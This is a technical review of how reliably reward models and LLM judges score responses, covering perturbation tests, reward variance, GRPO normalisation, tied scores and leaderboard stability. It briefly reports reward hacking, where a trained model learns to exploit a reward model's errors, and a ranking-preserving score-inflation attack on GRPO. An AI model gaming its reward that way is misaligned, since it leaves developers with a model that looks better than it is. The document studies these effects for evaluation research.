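| Quotation marks added | 91% → 92% | 92% → 91% | 95% → 95% |
| Typing errors (neighbouring keys) | 91% → 87% | 88% → 82% | 92% → 90% |
| Paraphrase | 91% → 75% | 88% → 80% | 92% → 82% |
| Lookalike letters | 90% → 59% | 88% → 53% | 92% → 59% |
| Answer formats swapped (mathematics) | 95% → 73% | 94% → 95% | 97% → 83% |
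| "# bad" after every line of both programs | 93% → 93% | 96% → 94% | 99% → 99% |
| "# bad" in the right program, "# good" in the wrong one | 93% → 22% | 96% → 56% | 99% → 42% |

The last change pushed the accuracy of eight of the ten models below chance, in one case from 96% to 10%. Their scores followed the comments, which have no effect on what a program does. When both programs carried the same "# bad" comments, most models' accuracy hardly changed, because a penalty shared by both programs cancels out when their scores are compared.

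The drop in accuracy understates how many pairs change order, because pairs that go from wrong to right offset pairs that go from right to wrong. For example, adding a random Twitter handle raised one model's accuracy from 71% to 80%. At least 9% of its pairs must have changed order, but the test counts this as an improvement.

### Training for a stable order

To make a reward model sturdier, Wu and colleagues trained one on human ratings with an extra penalty for scoring a response and its paraphrase differently:

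loss = (score − rating)² + 10 × (score − score of the paraphrase)²

The model saw only paraphrases in training, but it also became more robust to most of the other changes:

| Items | Ordinary training | With the paraphrase penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | 93.6% → 78.3% | 90.5% → 82.6% |
| Difficult chat | 70.6% → 54.1% | 66.4% → 57.7% |
| Safety | 84.6% → 75.3% | 78.9% → 73.1% |
| Reasoning | 86.6% → 65.9% | 84.9% → 69.1% |

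A smaller drop in accuracy is not always an improvement. On chat, the drop shrank from 15.3 points to 7.9, but 3.1 points of that reduction came from a lower starting accuracy. On safety, the more robust model was less accurate both before and after the changes.

In *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025) tried to teach reward models what should affect a score. A language model lists the qualities that matter for a question, such as factual accuracy, and rewrites answers to be better or worse on one of them. The reward model learns to prefer the better version. It also trains on pairs of answers attached to an unrelated question, and learns to score those equally, since neither is relevant.

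On a reconstruction of reWordBench, this method did better on 21 of 23 changes. Its accuracy fell by 19.8% of its original value, compared with 21.5% for an earlier method of robust training, so the two are almost equally fragile. In a version that used the open model Gemma 3 for the rewriting, the new method beat the earlier one by 3.2 points on changed items and 2.6 points on unchanged ones, so most of its advantage is better accuracy in general.

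### Changes that a ranking test misses

Neither test detects a change that shifts scores but keeps their order. Wu and colleagues found that some changes with little effect on accuracy still altered the scores drastically, and warned that this could destabilise training. *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (2026) counts changed verdicts in models that score recordings of a robot on how well it followed an instruction. Under one kind of paraphrase, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and Llama 4 Scout switched between failure and success on more than half of the recordings, though the robot's behaviour was identical.

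Scores can also bunch together. Suppose a reward model gives three responses 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, and a new version gives them 0.0009, 0.0006 and 0.0003. Both versions have the same ranking accuracy and the same best-of-three winner.

Training is different because the model's weights change in proportion to the scores. In the simplest case, where each response has its own adjustable weight, the update to a response's weight is

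push = probability of the response × (its score − the average score)

The average covers all the responses the model might give to the prompt, weighted by probability. If the three responses are equally likely, the best one gets a push of 0.1 under the old version and 0.0001 under the new one.

### Reward variance

Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) turned this observation into theorems in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* The theorems center on reward variance, the average squared distance between a response's score and the average score for its prompt. This equals half the average squared difference between the scores of two randomly drawn responses to the same prompt. The responses are drawn from the model being trained, so a reward model may give one language model's responses widely different scores and another's nearly equal ones.

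Earlier work had shown that the gradient, which sets the direction and size of each update, vanishes when reward variance is low. That alone doesn't prove that training is slow, because the gradient might grow quickly after a few steps. Razin and colleagues showed that the higher derivatives vanish too, which prevents this. The time needed to raise the average reward by a given amount is then at least

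constant × (average reward variance)^(−1/3)

This holds for both the reward model's own scores and the true quality they are meant to measure. Shrinking the differences between scores 1,000-fold cuts the variance a million-fold, so the minimum time rises 100-fold. In the simple case with one weight per response, a similar bound rises 1,000-fold.

Their next theorem compares two reward models. For any starting model, there is a perfectly accurate reward model that takes arbitrarily long to improve true quality, and an almost completely inaccurate one that is fast. The proof constructs both:

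- The accurate model puts every response in the right order but squeezes all the scores into a tiny interval.
- The inaccurate model gives one good response a score of 1 and all the others scores near 0, in the wrong order.

With 1,000 possible responses, the inaccurate reward model may order only 0.2% of pairs correctly, the pairs that include the good response. Training still moves quickly towards that response if the starting model already produces it reasonably often.

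The theorem shows only that such reward models exist. Razin and colleagues stress that at almost any level of accuracy, some reward models work well for training and others work badly. The proof also assumes exact gradients and a separate weight for each response, and neither assumption holds when training a real language model.

For best-of-n, however, they prove that a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal, because the response it scores highest is also the best of the n. Moving the scores closer together does no harm unless rounding creates ties. Real reward models are not perfectly accurate, and they can rank most responses well but still fail to score the best one highest.

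### What happened in experiments

Razin and colleagues tested the theory on Pythia-2.8B, a small open language model. They used ArmoRM, a strong existing reward model, as a stand-in for true quality. They trained five reward models on different mixtures of Pythia's own responses and responses from a public dataset. They made a sixth by dividing ArmoRM's scores by 1,000 on half the prompts, which preserved its exact ranking of the responses to each prompt.

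| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on Pythia's responses | Accuracy on dataset responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on 100% Pythia responses | 0.63 | 66% | 63% |
| 75% | 0.62 | 66% | 73% |
| 50% | 0.56 | 64% | 76% |
| 25% | 0.44 | 62% | 75% |
| 0% | 0.31 | 59% | 76% |
| ArmoRM, squeezed on half the prompts | 0.11 | 100% | 100% |
| ArmoRM itself | 0.26 | 100% | 100% |

The squeezed model improved true quality much more slowly than less accurate models did. For roughly the first pass through the training prompts, one of the trained reward models even beat ArmoRM, which defined true quality. Over longer runs, the less accurate models lost their advantage. True quality levelled off sooner with them and could start to fall, because Pythia learned to exploit their errors (reward hacking).

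The squeeze had to be uneven because Razin and colleagues divided each reward model's scores by their standard deviation over 5,000 responses, which would have undone a uniform squeeze. The result therefore shows what happens when a reward model provides almost no training signal on half of its prompts. This division also means that the variances in the table are shares of the total variation. For ArmoRM, only 26% of the variation was between responses to the same prompt, and the rest was between prompts.

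Across the six reward models other than ArmoRM itself, reward variance had a correlation of 0.83 with the gain in true quality after half a pass through the prompts, compared with −0.28 for accuracy on Pythia's responses. But six models are very few, and one of them was built to be accurate but slow to train with. In four variations of the experiment with the smaller Pythia-1B, the correlation between reward variance and the gain in true quality was only 0.26 to 0.41, while its correlation with the rise in the reward model's own scores was 0.66 to 0.94. A large variance speeds up training towards whatever the reward model favours, and accuracy determines whether that improves true quality.

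Tests with four public reward models fit this explanation. RM-Gemma-2B had the highest variance for all three main language models, and training with it raised its own scores the most. It was also the least accurate on the models' responses, and it never produced the largest gain in true quality. A different reward model was best for each language model, though some margins were within the variation between runs. On one version of Llama 3.2 1B, a reward model with a RewardBench score of 74.5 produced a gain of 0.32, compared with 0.28 for one with a score of 90.9.

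### Errors that speed up training

*When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up from the same Princeton group, showed that some ranking errors help training, so variance doesn't explain everything either. In one simulation, the best response had a true reward of 1, a mediocre one 0.8 and all others −1. The mediocre response was much more likely at the start, so training first concentrated on it and then stalled. When the researchers gave the mediocre response an incorrect reward of −1, training went straight to the best response.

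They found a similar effect when they trained Qwen3-1.7B to follow two formatting instructions at once. If one instruction was much easier, giving half the reward for following just one could lead the model to learn only the easier one. Rewarding the model only when it followed both could get it to learn both. This didn't happen for every pair, and giving half the reward sometimes worked better.

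A wrong score has a negligible effect, however, if the model almost never produces the response, and usually also if the score is below the model's average. Shang and colleagues therefore devised a version of ranking accuracy that does not penalize errors of the second kind. When they trained four language models with 13 reward models each, the new measure usually predicted the gains better than ordinary accuracy did, but its correlation with the gains stayed below 0.4.

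### Which changes does training cancel?

Whether a change in scores matters also depends on the training method. Most methods subtract a baseline, such as the average score of several responses to the same prompt, and some then divide by the standard deviation of those scores. The result is called the advantage, and a positive advantage makes a response more likely. In this table, A, B and C are sampled responses to one prompt, and A wins best-of-three in every row:

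| Change | Scores of A, B, C | Average subtracted | Also divided by standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.9, 0.6, 0.3 | +0.3, 0, −0.3 | +1, 0, −1 |
| 5 added to all | 5.9, 5.6, 5.3 | +0.3, 0, −0.3 | +1, 0, −1 |
| All divided by 1,000 | 0.0009, 0.0006, 0.0003 | +0.0003, 0, −0.0003 | +1, 0, −1 |
| A raised to 9 | 9, 0.6, 0.3 | +5.7, −2.7, −3 | +1.15, −0.55, −0.61 |

Comparison training leaves an arbitrary constant in each prompt's scores, which subtracting the prompt's average score removes. *Residual Advantage* (2026) shows that even without a baseline, a constant that doesn't depend on the response leaves the expected gradient unchanged. It does affect the noise in the gradient. If all scores are near 100, training strongly pushes up the probability of every sampled response, and these pushes cancel only over many samples.

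The shifts that Wu and colleagues observed are therefore harmless in training if they affect all responses to a prompt equally. A shift that depends on a response's style or format does not cancel out, and the model being trained can learn to produce that style or format.

The level can also affect training through normalisation. If a developer divides all scores by one standard deviation calculated across prompts, as Razin and colleagues did, large arbitrary differences between prompts increase that standard deviation and so shrink the score gaps between responses to the same prompt.

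**A change of scale.** Training usually maximises

average score − λ × distance from the starting model

where the distance is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how much the model's probabilities have changed, and λ sets the weight of this penalty. Dividing all scores by 10 has the same effect on the best attainable model as multiplying λ by 10. That model multiplies each response's starting probability by e^(score/λ) and rescales the results to add up to 1. Take two equally likely responses whose scores differ by 0.1, and let λ be 0.05, the value in Razin and colleagues' experiments. The better response ends up with a probability of 88%. If the gap shrinks to 0.01, it gets only 55%, however long training lasts.

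Multiplying the scores by a large number does not reliably fix low variance. Razin and colleagues point out that when the true gradient is tiny, an estimate from a few samples may be mostly noise, and the multiplication enlarges that noise too. In their preliminary experiments, rescaling didn't change the overall pattern.

GRPO, a widely used training method, samples a group of responses to each prompt, subtracts the group's average reward from each response's reward, and divides by the group's standard deviation. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) identifies this division as what separates GRPO from methods that only subtract a baseline. Because of the division, shrinking all the rewards in a group by the same factor has no effect on the result. With two responses per group, only the sign of the difference between their rewards remains, as *When Rewards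 Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) notes, so training uses only their order.

The drawback is that GRPO treats trivial score differences like important ones. *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026) gives the example of eight responses, seven with equal scores and one a single step higher. The higher one gets an advantage of 2.47 and the others −0.35, however small the step. If the step is noise, the model gets a full-sized update in a random direction. *RAGEN-2* (2026) proves that the minimum noise in GRPO's gradient estimate is inversely proportional to reward variance. If all eight scores are equal, there is no training signal, and *LLM-as-a-Tutor* (2026) describes methods that choose training prompts by their reward variance for this reason.

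This is a practical problem with reward models trained on comparisons, because their scores are often noisy and close together. In *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025), leaving out the division by the standard deviation improved the quality and variety of a model's responses. A compromise in *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* is to divide by the standard deviation of the whole batch, which corrects the overall scale but keeps small gaps small.

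Division within a group also lets an attack that preserves the ranking affect training. In the last row of the table, someone inflates the score of A, which was already the best. The ranking doesn't change, but B's advantage falls from 0 to −0.55, almost as low as C's. *Dual-Channel Robust Group-Relative Policy Optimization via Advantage and Sequence-Weight Estimation* (2026) proves that, in general, one abnormal score changes the advantages of the whole group. The division limits the inflated response's own advantage but removes most of the difference between the others.

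A robustness test for training should therefore compare advantages as well as rankings, using responses from the model in training and the developer's own normalisation. This matters even for Wu and colleagues' more robust reward model. It was trained with a penalty on score differences between paraphrases, which can be reduced by shrinking all the scores, so the gaps between better and worse responses may have narrowed too. Wu and colleagues tested the model by using it to pick the best of 64 responses and by fine-tuning a language model on the responses it picked. It did better than the ordinary reward model in both tests, but the results depend only on the order of the scores, so they could not have shown whether the gaps had narrowed.

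## Can a judge with good overall agreement still pick the wrong answer?

Best-of-n selection depends only on how a judge orders the responses to a single prompt. But developers often check a judge by pooling the responses to many prompts and calculating one correlation between its scores and the reference labels. Landesberg found that a respectable pooled correlation can be a poor guide to how well the judge chooses.

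The study used 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a site where people chat with anonymous models. Each prompt had four responses from Meta's Llama models: two from the same 70-billion-parameter model, one from that model with different standing instructions, and one from a 405-billion-parameter model. The judge, GPT-5 according to the paper, scored each response alone from 0 to 100. Each response had a reference label between 0 and 1. The correlation between scores and labels was 0.47 across all 20,000 responses, but only 0.27 among responses to the same prompt.

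### Agreement about prompts and agreement about responses

To calculate the within-prompt correlation, Landesberg splits each score into two parts:

score = average score for the prompt + the response's deviation from that average

The labels split in the same way, and the within-prompt correlation is the correlation between the two sets of deviations. Differences between prompts accounted for 74% of the variance in the judge's scores and 81% in the labels. The rest, 26% and 19%, came from differences between responses to the same prompt.

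All four candidates share the prompt's average, so only their deviations from it affect the choice. A judge that gives low scores to every answer to a hard question when they are all poor will have a higher overall correlation, but this doesn't help it find the best of those answers.

The variance shares also show how little of the 0.47 comes from telling responses apart. The overall correlation is a weighted sum:

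overall = √(0.74 × 0.81) × correlation between prompt averages + √(0.26 × 0.19) × within-prompt correlation

The weights are about 0.77 and 0.22, so the within-prompt correlation contributes only 0.22 × 0.27, or 0.06. If the judge had ordered the responses to each prompt at random, its overall correlation would still have been about 0.41.

### How much the choice gains

Landesberg measures the choice itself in two ways. Top-1 accuracy is how often the judge picks the response with the highest label. It was 31.6%, when random picks would be right 25% of the time. Recovery is the share of the possible improvement over random choice that the judge achieves:

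recovery = (average quality of the judge's picks − average quality of random picks) / (average quality of the best responses − average quality of random picks)

The judge's recovery was 21%. In the earlier example of responses worth 0.90, 0.70, 0.69 and 0.68, a random pick is worth about 0.74 on average, so a judge that picks the second-best response, worth 0.70, does worse than chance. That mistake loses 0.20, but if the best response were worth 0.71, the same mistake would lose only 0.01. Top-1 accuracy treats the two mistakes as equal, while recovery takes the size of the loss into account.

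When scores and quality are normally distributed and no scores tie, recovery equals the within-prompt correlation. With a correlation of 0.27, a response that scores one standard deviation above its prompt's average is on average only 0.27 standard deviations better than the others. The judge's favourite therefore has 27% of the advantage that the truly best response would have. Five other judges, tested on 500 of the prompts, came fairly close to this rule:

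| Judge | Overall correlation | Within-prompt correlation | Tied pairs | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.87 | 0.70 | 25% | 69% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.59 | 0.42 | 60% | 48% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.56 | 0.47 | 58% | 44% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.47 | 0.27 | 55% | 24% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.31 | 0.23 | 61% | 19% |

The overall correlation ranks these five judges in the same order as recovery does, so it has some use for choosing between judges on the same data. But it's a bad guide to how much a judge will help, and it can rise even when the judge's choices don't improve. When Landesberg recalibrated the five judges' scores with a monotone map, the overall correlation rose by an average of 23%, while recovery fell by 0.3 points.

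Both overall correlation and recovery also depend on which candidates are included. Each prompt in the main study had a fifth response, which a model had written to be deliberately unhelpful. Including it raised the overall correlation from 0.47 to 0.82 and recovery from 21% to 67%, although the judge was no better at telling the four ordinary responses apart. In practice, candidates often come from a single model and are more alike than these four. When Landesberg tested four samples from Llama 3.3 70B for each of 24 prompts, GPT-4.1-mini's overall correlation was 0.70, but its recovery was 2%. With so few prompts, the recovery figure could easily be far off.

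The gap was smaller on 512 mathematics problems, where the labels recorded whether each answer was correct. The overall correlation was 0.38, compared with 0.30 within prompts, and recovery was 30%. Only 30% of the variance in the labels was between prompts, so agreement about differences between prompts could add less to the overall correlation.

### Tied scores

The judge in the main study used only about 20 different scores, and it gave the same score to 67% of pairs of responses to the same prompt. Only 16% of those pairs had equal labels. For 99% of a sample of 500 prompts, at least two responses tied for the top score, so the system had to pick the winner at random. When two responses had different scores, the judge agreed with the labels 68% of the time. If each tie counts as half right, agreement falls to 55%, close to the 50% expected from random guessing.

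Twenty score levels would be enough if the judge spread its ratings evenly across them. In Landesberg's simulation with a fixed amount of noise, recovery was 58% with continuous scores, 55% with 20 levels and 41% with five. Real judges give most responses one of a few scores, and similar responses tend to get the same one.

Gondara, Novikova and colleagues (2026), in *The Format is the Filter*, measured this with three newer judges, which scored 15,406 responses to 4,000 prompts. The judges gave 75% to nearly 100% of their ratings on the 0–100 scale in multiples of five. To find the effective number of levels, the researchers divided 1 by the probability that two randomly chosen responses get the same score:

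| Format | Effective levels | Prompts with a tie for the top score |
|---|---|---|
| 0–100 | 7.0–9.9 | 40–47% |
| 1–5 | 3.3–4.2 | 60–66% |
| Accept or reject | 1.7–2.0 | 77–78% |

The 0–100 scale has 20 times as many scores as the 1–5 scale but gives only two to three times the resolution. Ties for the top score were still much rarer than in Landesberg's sample, perhaps because these responses came from a wider mix of models.

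Fewer ties did not clearly lead to better training data. Gondara and colleagues fine-tuned a small model on the responses that each format selected, and no format consistently beat another. Their test could have missed win-rate differences smaller than about 3 to 5 percentage points.

### Comparing responses to break ties

Asking a judge to compare responses directly should help if it can detect differences that its scores don't show. Landesberg tested this on 7,000 pairs. Direct comparison reduced ties from 59.8% to 3.9% and raised recovery from 21.1% to 61.2%. It was right on 78.5% of the pairs that had tied in score but not in their labels. The 7,000 pairs included 500 easy ones with a deliberately bad response, which raised recovery for both scoring and direct comparison.

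The results for best-of-four were mixed:

| Test | Recovery from separate scores | Recovery from comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Best of two, 7,000 pairs | 21.1% | 61.2% |
| Best of four, 3,741 prompts, incomplete comparisons | 20.7% | 51.3% |
| Best of four, all six pairs, GPT-4.1-mini, 100 prompts | 26.2% | 12.3% |
| Best of four, all six pairs, GPT-5, 40 prompts | 79.8% | 68.6% |

When the judges compared all six pairs, they did worse than when they scored each response separately, and they used about twice as many tokens. Both tests were small, but they are the closest to how a real system would use comparisons. Comparisons can also add biases, such as a preference for whichever response comes first.

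In the last row, GPT-5's separate scores recovered 80% of the possible gain, but only 21% in the main study. A sample of 40 prompts is unlikely to explain so large a difference.

An earlier paper, *Causal Judge Evaluation* (Landesberg and Narayan, 2025), suggests an explanation. It describes what appear to be the same prompts and responses, and reports that GPT-5 supplied the reference labels while GPT-4.1-nano, a much cheaper model, was the judge at temperature zero. It also reports that GPT-5 didn't offer temperature zero at the time, yet the later paper lists GPT-5 as the judge at that setting.

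If the main study's scores came from GPT-4.1-nano, its 21% recovery describes a weak judge, and the 80% may largely reflect GPT-5 agreeing with its own earlier ratings. The improvement from 21.1% to 61.2% would then come from changing both the format and the model, so it wouldn't measure the benefit of comparisons alone. The difference between overall and within-prompt agreement doesn't depend on which model produced the scores, since it also appears with the five other judges and on the mathematics problems.

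The labels are only a proxy for quality, no matter who produced them. The study also covers only one round of selection with a fixed judge. If a developer trained a model on the selected responses and then repeated the process, the new responses could exploit the judge's errors.

### Average score or most likely score

Using the judge's uncertainty can break ties with less computation. Before a language model writes a score, it assigns a probability to each possible score. Suppose it gives response A a 60% chance of a 4 and a 40% chance of a 5, and gives response B a 60% chance of a 4 and a 40% chance of a 3. The most likely score is 4 for both, but the averages are 4.4 and 3.6. As Wang and colleagues point out, taking the most likely score discards all information about the shape of the distribution. For yes-or-no verdicts, *Auditing the Judge* (2026) likewise uses the probability of "yes"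 as the score because the verdicts themselves contain too many ties.

*Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) compared the judge's average score with its most likely score in 120 cases, and the average was more accurate in 92. Averaging usually worked better when the judge gave its score without writing out its reasoning first, probably because the reasoning commits the judge to one score. *JudgeMoE* (Liu, James and colleagues, 2026) tested six small open models, including the fairly recent Qwen3.5-9B. In most of the usable runs, the average score agreed better with human ratings than the most likely score did.

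Reading a judge's score from its token probabilities can go wrong on a 0–100 scale, because a model may write a number one digit at a time. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) found that with its judge, this method would have recorded a score of 85 as 8. Operators can avoid the problem by sampling several scores for each response and averaging them.

In *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques*, Lail and Markham (2026) tried this with larger and newer models on 1,753 prompts from RewardBench 2. With one score per response, GPT-5.4 picked the best of four responses 71.7% of the time. Averaging eight scores raised that to 81.5% and reduced ties from 20.4% to 4.5%. Most of the gain came from the first three scores.

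Much of this improvement may come from Lail and Markham counting every tie as a wrong answer. If each tie was between the right response and one rival, breaking ties at random would have given accuracies of about 82% and 84%. They also compared the average with a single random score rather than the most likely one, and they switched off the models' reasoning. So averaging still helps fairly recent models separate candidates, but it may help less when judges reason before scoring. Both researchers work for Composo AI, an evaluation company.

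Landesberg's results also suggest that breaking ties is easier than breaking them correctly. Averaging five scores per response reduced the share of prompts with a tie for first place from 99% to 29%, but accuracy rose only from 48.4% to 51.4%. Rescoring only the two leading responses, and only when their scores were close, kept 87% of the accuracy gain with about eight calls per prompt instead of 20.

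### Measuring stability within each set

A stability test that pools responses to many prompts has the same weakness as the overall correlation. Suppose an operator rewords the judge's instructions in Landesberg's main study, and each prompt's average score stays the same while the deviations from that average change completely at random. The correlation between the old and new scores would still be about 0.74, because 74% of the variance is between prompts, but the judge's old preferences among the responses to a prompt would not predict its new ones.

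For best-of-n, an operator therefore has to compare the rankings separately for each prompt and choose a measure that doesn't hide ties. Kendall's τ, as defined earlier, divides by the total number of pairs. A common variant, τ-b, uses a smaller divisor when there are ties. In an example from Gondara and colleagues, the correct order of three responses is A, B, C, and a judge accepts A and B but rejects C. Ordinary τ is 0.67 and τ-b is 0.82, but the system picks A only half the time because A and B are tied.

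This happened with real judges too. For DeepSeek-V4-Flash, τ-b was higher for accept-or-reject verdicts than for 0–100 scores (0.55 against 0.52). But choosing by verdict selected one of the reference's top-rated responses on only 51% of prompts, compared with 61% when choosing by score.

Ties also lower decision stability, even when no score changes. If two responses share the top score, random tie-breaking has a one in two chance of picking the same response in two runs. If four share it, the chance is one in four. An operator can calculate this chance for any two runs by multiplying each response's probability of selection in the first run by its probability in the second, then adding the products. Always picking the first tied response would make the choice repeatable but no more likely to be right.

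## Do leaderboards keep their order when individual verdicts change?

A leaderboard averages verdicts over hundreds of prompts, so errors in opposite directions mostly cancel, whereas best-of-n selection depends on a few verdicts on a single prompt. If the errors on different prompts are random and independent, each with standard deviation s, the error of the average over m prompts has standard deviation s/√m. With 500 prompts, that is about s/22.

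Averaging verdicts can still leave two systems in the wrong order if their scores differ by less than the remaining error. It also doesn't remove errors that consistently favour one system, because those errors don't cancel out.

### The same judge, run three times

*Behind Aggregate Scores* (Yorke, 2026) measured how much individual verdicts and the overall score change on Arena-Hard. Yorke kept the answers from two OpenAI models, GPT-4.1 mini and o3-mini, fixed throughout. Another OpenAI model, GPT-4.1, judged each of the 500 pairs of answers in both orders on a five-level scale. Yorke averaged the two verdicts to score each prompt as a win, tie or loss for GPT-4.1 mini. In October 2026, Yorke ran this setup three times with the same model version at temperature zero.

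On average, 21.2% of prompts changed outcome between two runs. But the overall score, on a scale from 0 to 100, was 52.8, 54.0 and 53.5, so runs differed by only 0.5 to 1.2 points. Of the 105 prompts that changed outcome between the first two runs, 56 moved in favour of GPT-4.1 mini and 49 in favour of o3-mini. Yorke's confidence intervals imply that the change in a single prompt's score had a standard deviation of about 13 points. Dividing this by the square root of the number of prompts gives a standard deviation of 0.6 points for the change in the overall score, which is consistent with the observed differences.

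Most of the changes moved a prompt into or out of a tie, and only 2.0% of prompts reversed their winner. The outcome changed for 43% of the prompts that had tied in a separate run, compared with about 5% of those with the largest margins. Yorke deliberately chose two models that were nearly level, so a less even pair would probably show fewer changes.

Even so, a one-point change can alter a model's rank when scores are close. When Yorke placed each run among Arena-Hard's published results for 27 other models, GPT-4.1 mini ranked 11th, 7th and 11th, because several models scored within about two points of it.

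Yorke also changed the judge's instructions, and in an earlier experiment in May replaced the judge itself:

| Change | Change in overall score | Outcomes changed |
|---|---|---|
| None (rerun) | 0.5 to 1.2 | 21.2% |
| Criteria that put accuracy first | 0.5 | 26.9% |
| Verdict without reasoning | 4.1 | 41.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash as judge | 0.2 | 38.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 as judge | 4.0 | 35.0% |

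Gemini changed more outcomes than Claude did but hardly moved the score, because its changes cancelled out. Claude's changes mostly went against GPT-4.1 mini, and adding more prompts would not remove a shift like that. Yorke ran each replacement judge only once, with somewhat different settings, so these two rows are less certain than the others.

A four-point shift doesn't reorder a leaderboard if it affects every system equally. The order is more likely to change when a leaderboard scores new systems with a new judge or prompt and keeps the old scores for the rest.

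The setup without reasoning was much more repeatable than the original, with 5.6% of outcomes changing on a rerun. But the share of ties rose from 18.5% to 43.5%. When Yorke combined this setup with the accuracy criteria, 2.0% of outcomes changed on a rerun, and 52.7% of prompts were ties. An operator who chose a setup for repeatability alone would pick this combination, even though it ties the systems on more than half of the prompts.

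### The smallest gap a leaderboard can resolve

The flip rates that Ayyagari measured, from about 0.1% to 10%, turned out to be a poor guide to whether the leading systems stayed the same. The table shows the results for ten systems on Arena-Hard, with ranges where the answer depends on how ties are broken:

| Judge | Verdicts that differ between two runs | Chance that the top three change | Chance that the top five change |
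|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.13% | 0% | 36–56% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.6% | 0% | 53% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.9% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 5.2% | 51–62% | 38% |

Haiku almost never changed a verdict, yet its top five were unstable because two systems were nearly tied for fifth place. Gemini changed its verdicts about 38 times as often but always had the same top five. The stability of any fixed-size selection depends on the gap between systems at the cutoff as well as on how often verdicts change. Every judge kept the same system in first place in all ten of its runs.

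These reruns all used the same 500 prompts, which are only a sample of what people might ask. To include this source of error, Ayyagari repeatedly drew new sets of prompts from the existing ones, with some prompts appearing more than once and others not at all. A pair of neighbouring systems counted as unresolved if the higher-ranked one stayed ahead in fewer than 95% of these sets. On Arena-Hard, six or seven of the nine neighbouring pairs were unresolved, depending on the judge. On AlpacaEval 2, a similar benchmark with 805 prompts, two to four were unresolved.

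Removing the judge's randomness from the calculation made almost no difference. Five to seven of the nine pairs on Arena-Hard would remain unresolved even with a perfectly repeatable judge.

Ayyagari concludes that the data do not support claims based on gaps below 3 percentage points on Arena-Hard or 0.2 points on MT-Bench, which has only 80 prompts. These thresholds depend on which systems are being compared. A rough calculation shows why a threshold near 3 is plausible. Suppose a win is worth 100 points and the difference between two systems' results on a prompt has a standard deviation of 40 points. Over 500 prompts, the average difference has a standard error of 40/√500, or about 1.8 points. To be significant in a one-sided test at the 95% level, the gap must be at least 1.64 times that, or about 2.9 points.

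The same calculation shows how little reruns help. Suppose the judge's randomness adds an independent error of 15 points per prompt:

| Prompts | Runs per prompt | Standard error of the gap |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 1 | 1.9 points |
| 500 | 5 | 1.8 points |
| 2,500 | 1 | 0.9 points |

The last two rows use the same number of judge calls. Ayyagari recommends at least five runs for any published result. Repeated runs are a good way to measure how noisy a judge is, but new prompts do far more to separate the systems. New prompts also cost more, because every system has to answer them.

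### How stable are other leaderboards?

Some benchmark studies report very stable rankings. In *LLMEval-Fair*, Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2025) tested models on questions from Chinese university exams, with GPT-4o scoring each answer from 0 to 3. They expressed each model's total as a percentage of the leading model's. They drew three samples of 1,000 questions, one of 2,000 and one of 4,000, and five models finished in the same order every time.

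This was a fairly easy test, because neighbouring models were 2.6 to 4.6 points apart on average. GPT-4o's score ranged from 88.1 to 91.5, and four other models on the full leaderboard score within that range. But much of this movement was shared. All four models below the leader gained 1.6 to 3.4 points between the first and third samples, and a shared gain does not change their order.

Zhang and colleagues also had three judges score 13 models' answers to the same 100 questions. The judges' rankings had Spearman correlations of 0.85 to 0.90. Kendall's τ was 0.69 to 0.78, so any two of the judges disagreed on the order of roughly 11% to 15% of model pairs.

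Agreement on single answers did not predict agreement on the ranking. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro gave identical scores to 81.5% of the answers, more than any other pair of judges, but their rankings were the least alike. Gemini and Doubao, a model from ByteDance, gave identical scores to only 74.5% of the answers but had the most similar rankings. Three pairs of judges are too few to establish a pattern.

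In *Omni-Persona* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026), replacing the judge changed the models' scores more than their order. The benchmark tests whether models can recognise a person from a picture, a voice clip or a description and answer questions about them. The usual judge was GPT-5.4-mini. A stronger judge, GPT-5.6 Sol, gave most of the 11 models lower scores on the questions it judged, but the overall rankings under the two judges had a correlation of 0.91. With Gemini 3.1 Pro as the replacement, the correlation was 0.89.

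Those correlations overstate how well the judges agreed. Of the 750 questions, 359 concern a person who is missing from the material. A program scores these by looking for phrases such as "I can't decide", so changing the judge can't affect their scores. On the 391 questions that the judges scored, the correlations with the original ranking were only 0.66 and 0.63.

Dalerci, Michael and colleagues (2026), in *MÖVE*, came to a more cautious conclusion about their own benchmark, which compares 39 models on tasks from German public administration:

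| Task | Range of scores | Typical width of a 95% interval | Neighbours with separate intervals | Models level with the leader, including it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summarisation | 0.46–0.78 | 0.015 | 7 of 38 | 1 |
| Question answering | 0.49–0.70 | 0.028 | 2 of 38 | 16 |
| Topic extraction | 0.33–0.67 | 0.037 | 1 of 38 | 7 |

The average score gap between neighbours in the ranking is less than 0.01 on every task. When Dalerci and colleagues ran their judge ten times on 200 answers per task, the 95% intervals for its average scores were 0.009 to 0.021 wide. The judge's randomness alone was therefore about as large as those gaps. They recommend reading the rankings for question answering and topic extraction as broad tiers.

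Their test of separation is stricter than it needs to be. All the models answer the same questions, so a hard set lowers every model's score and widens every model's interval without affecting the order. A paired test like Ayyagari's removes this shared variation and would probably separate more neighbouring models.

The weighting of datasets also affects the tiers. Dalerci and colleagues weight every dataset equally, including their own small ones about German administration. When they weighted datasets by size instead, the intervals shrank by 56% to 68%, and the number of models tied with the leader in question answering fell from 16 to four. They kept equal weights because the more precise ranking would mostly reflect existing public datasets.

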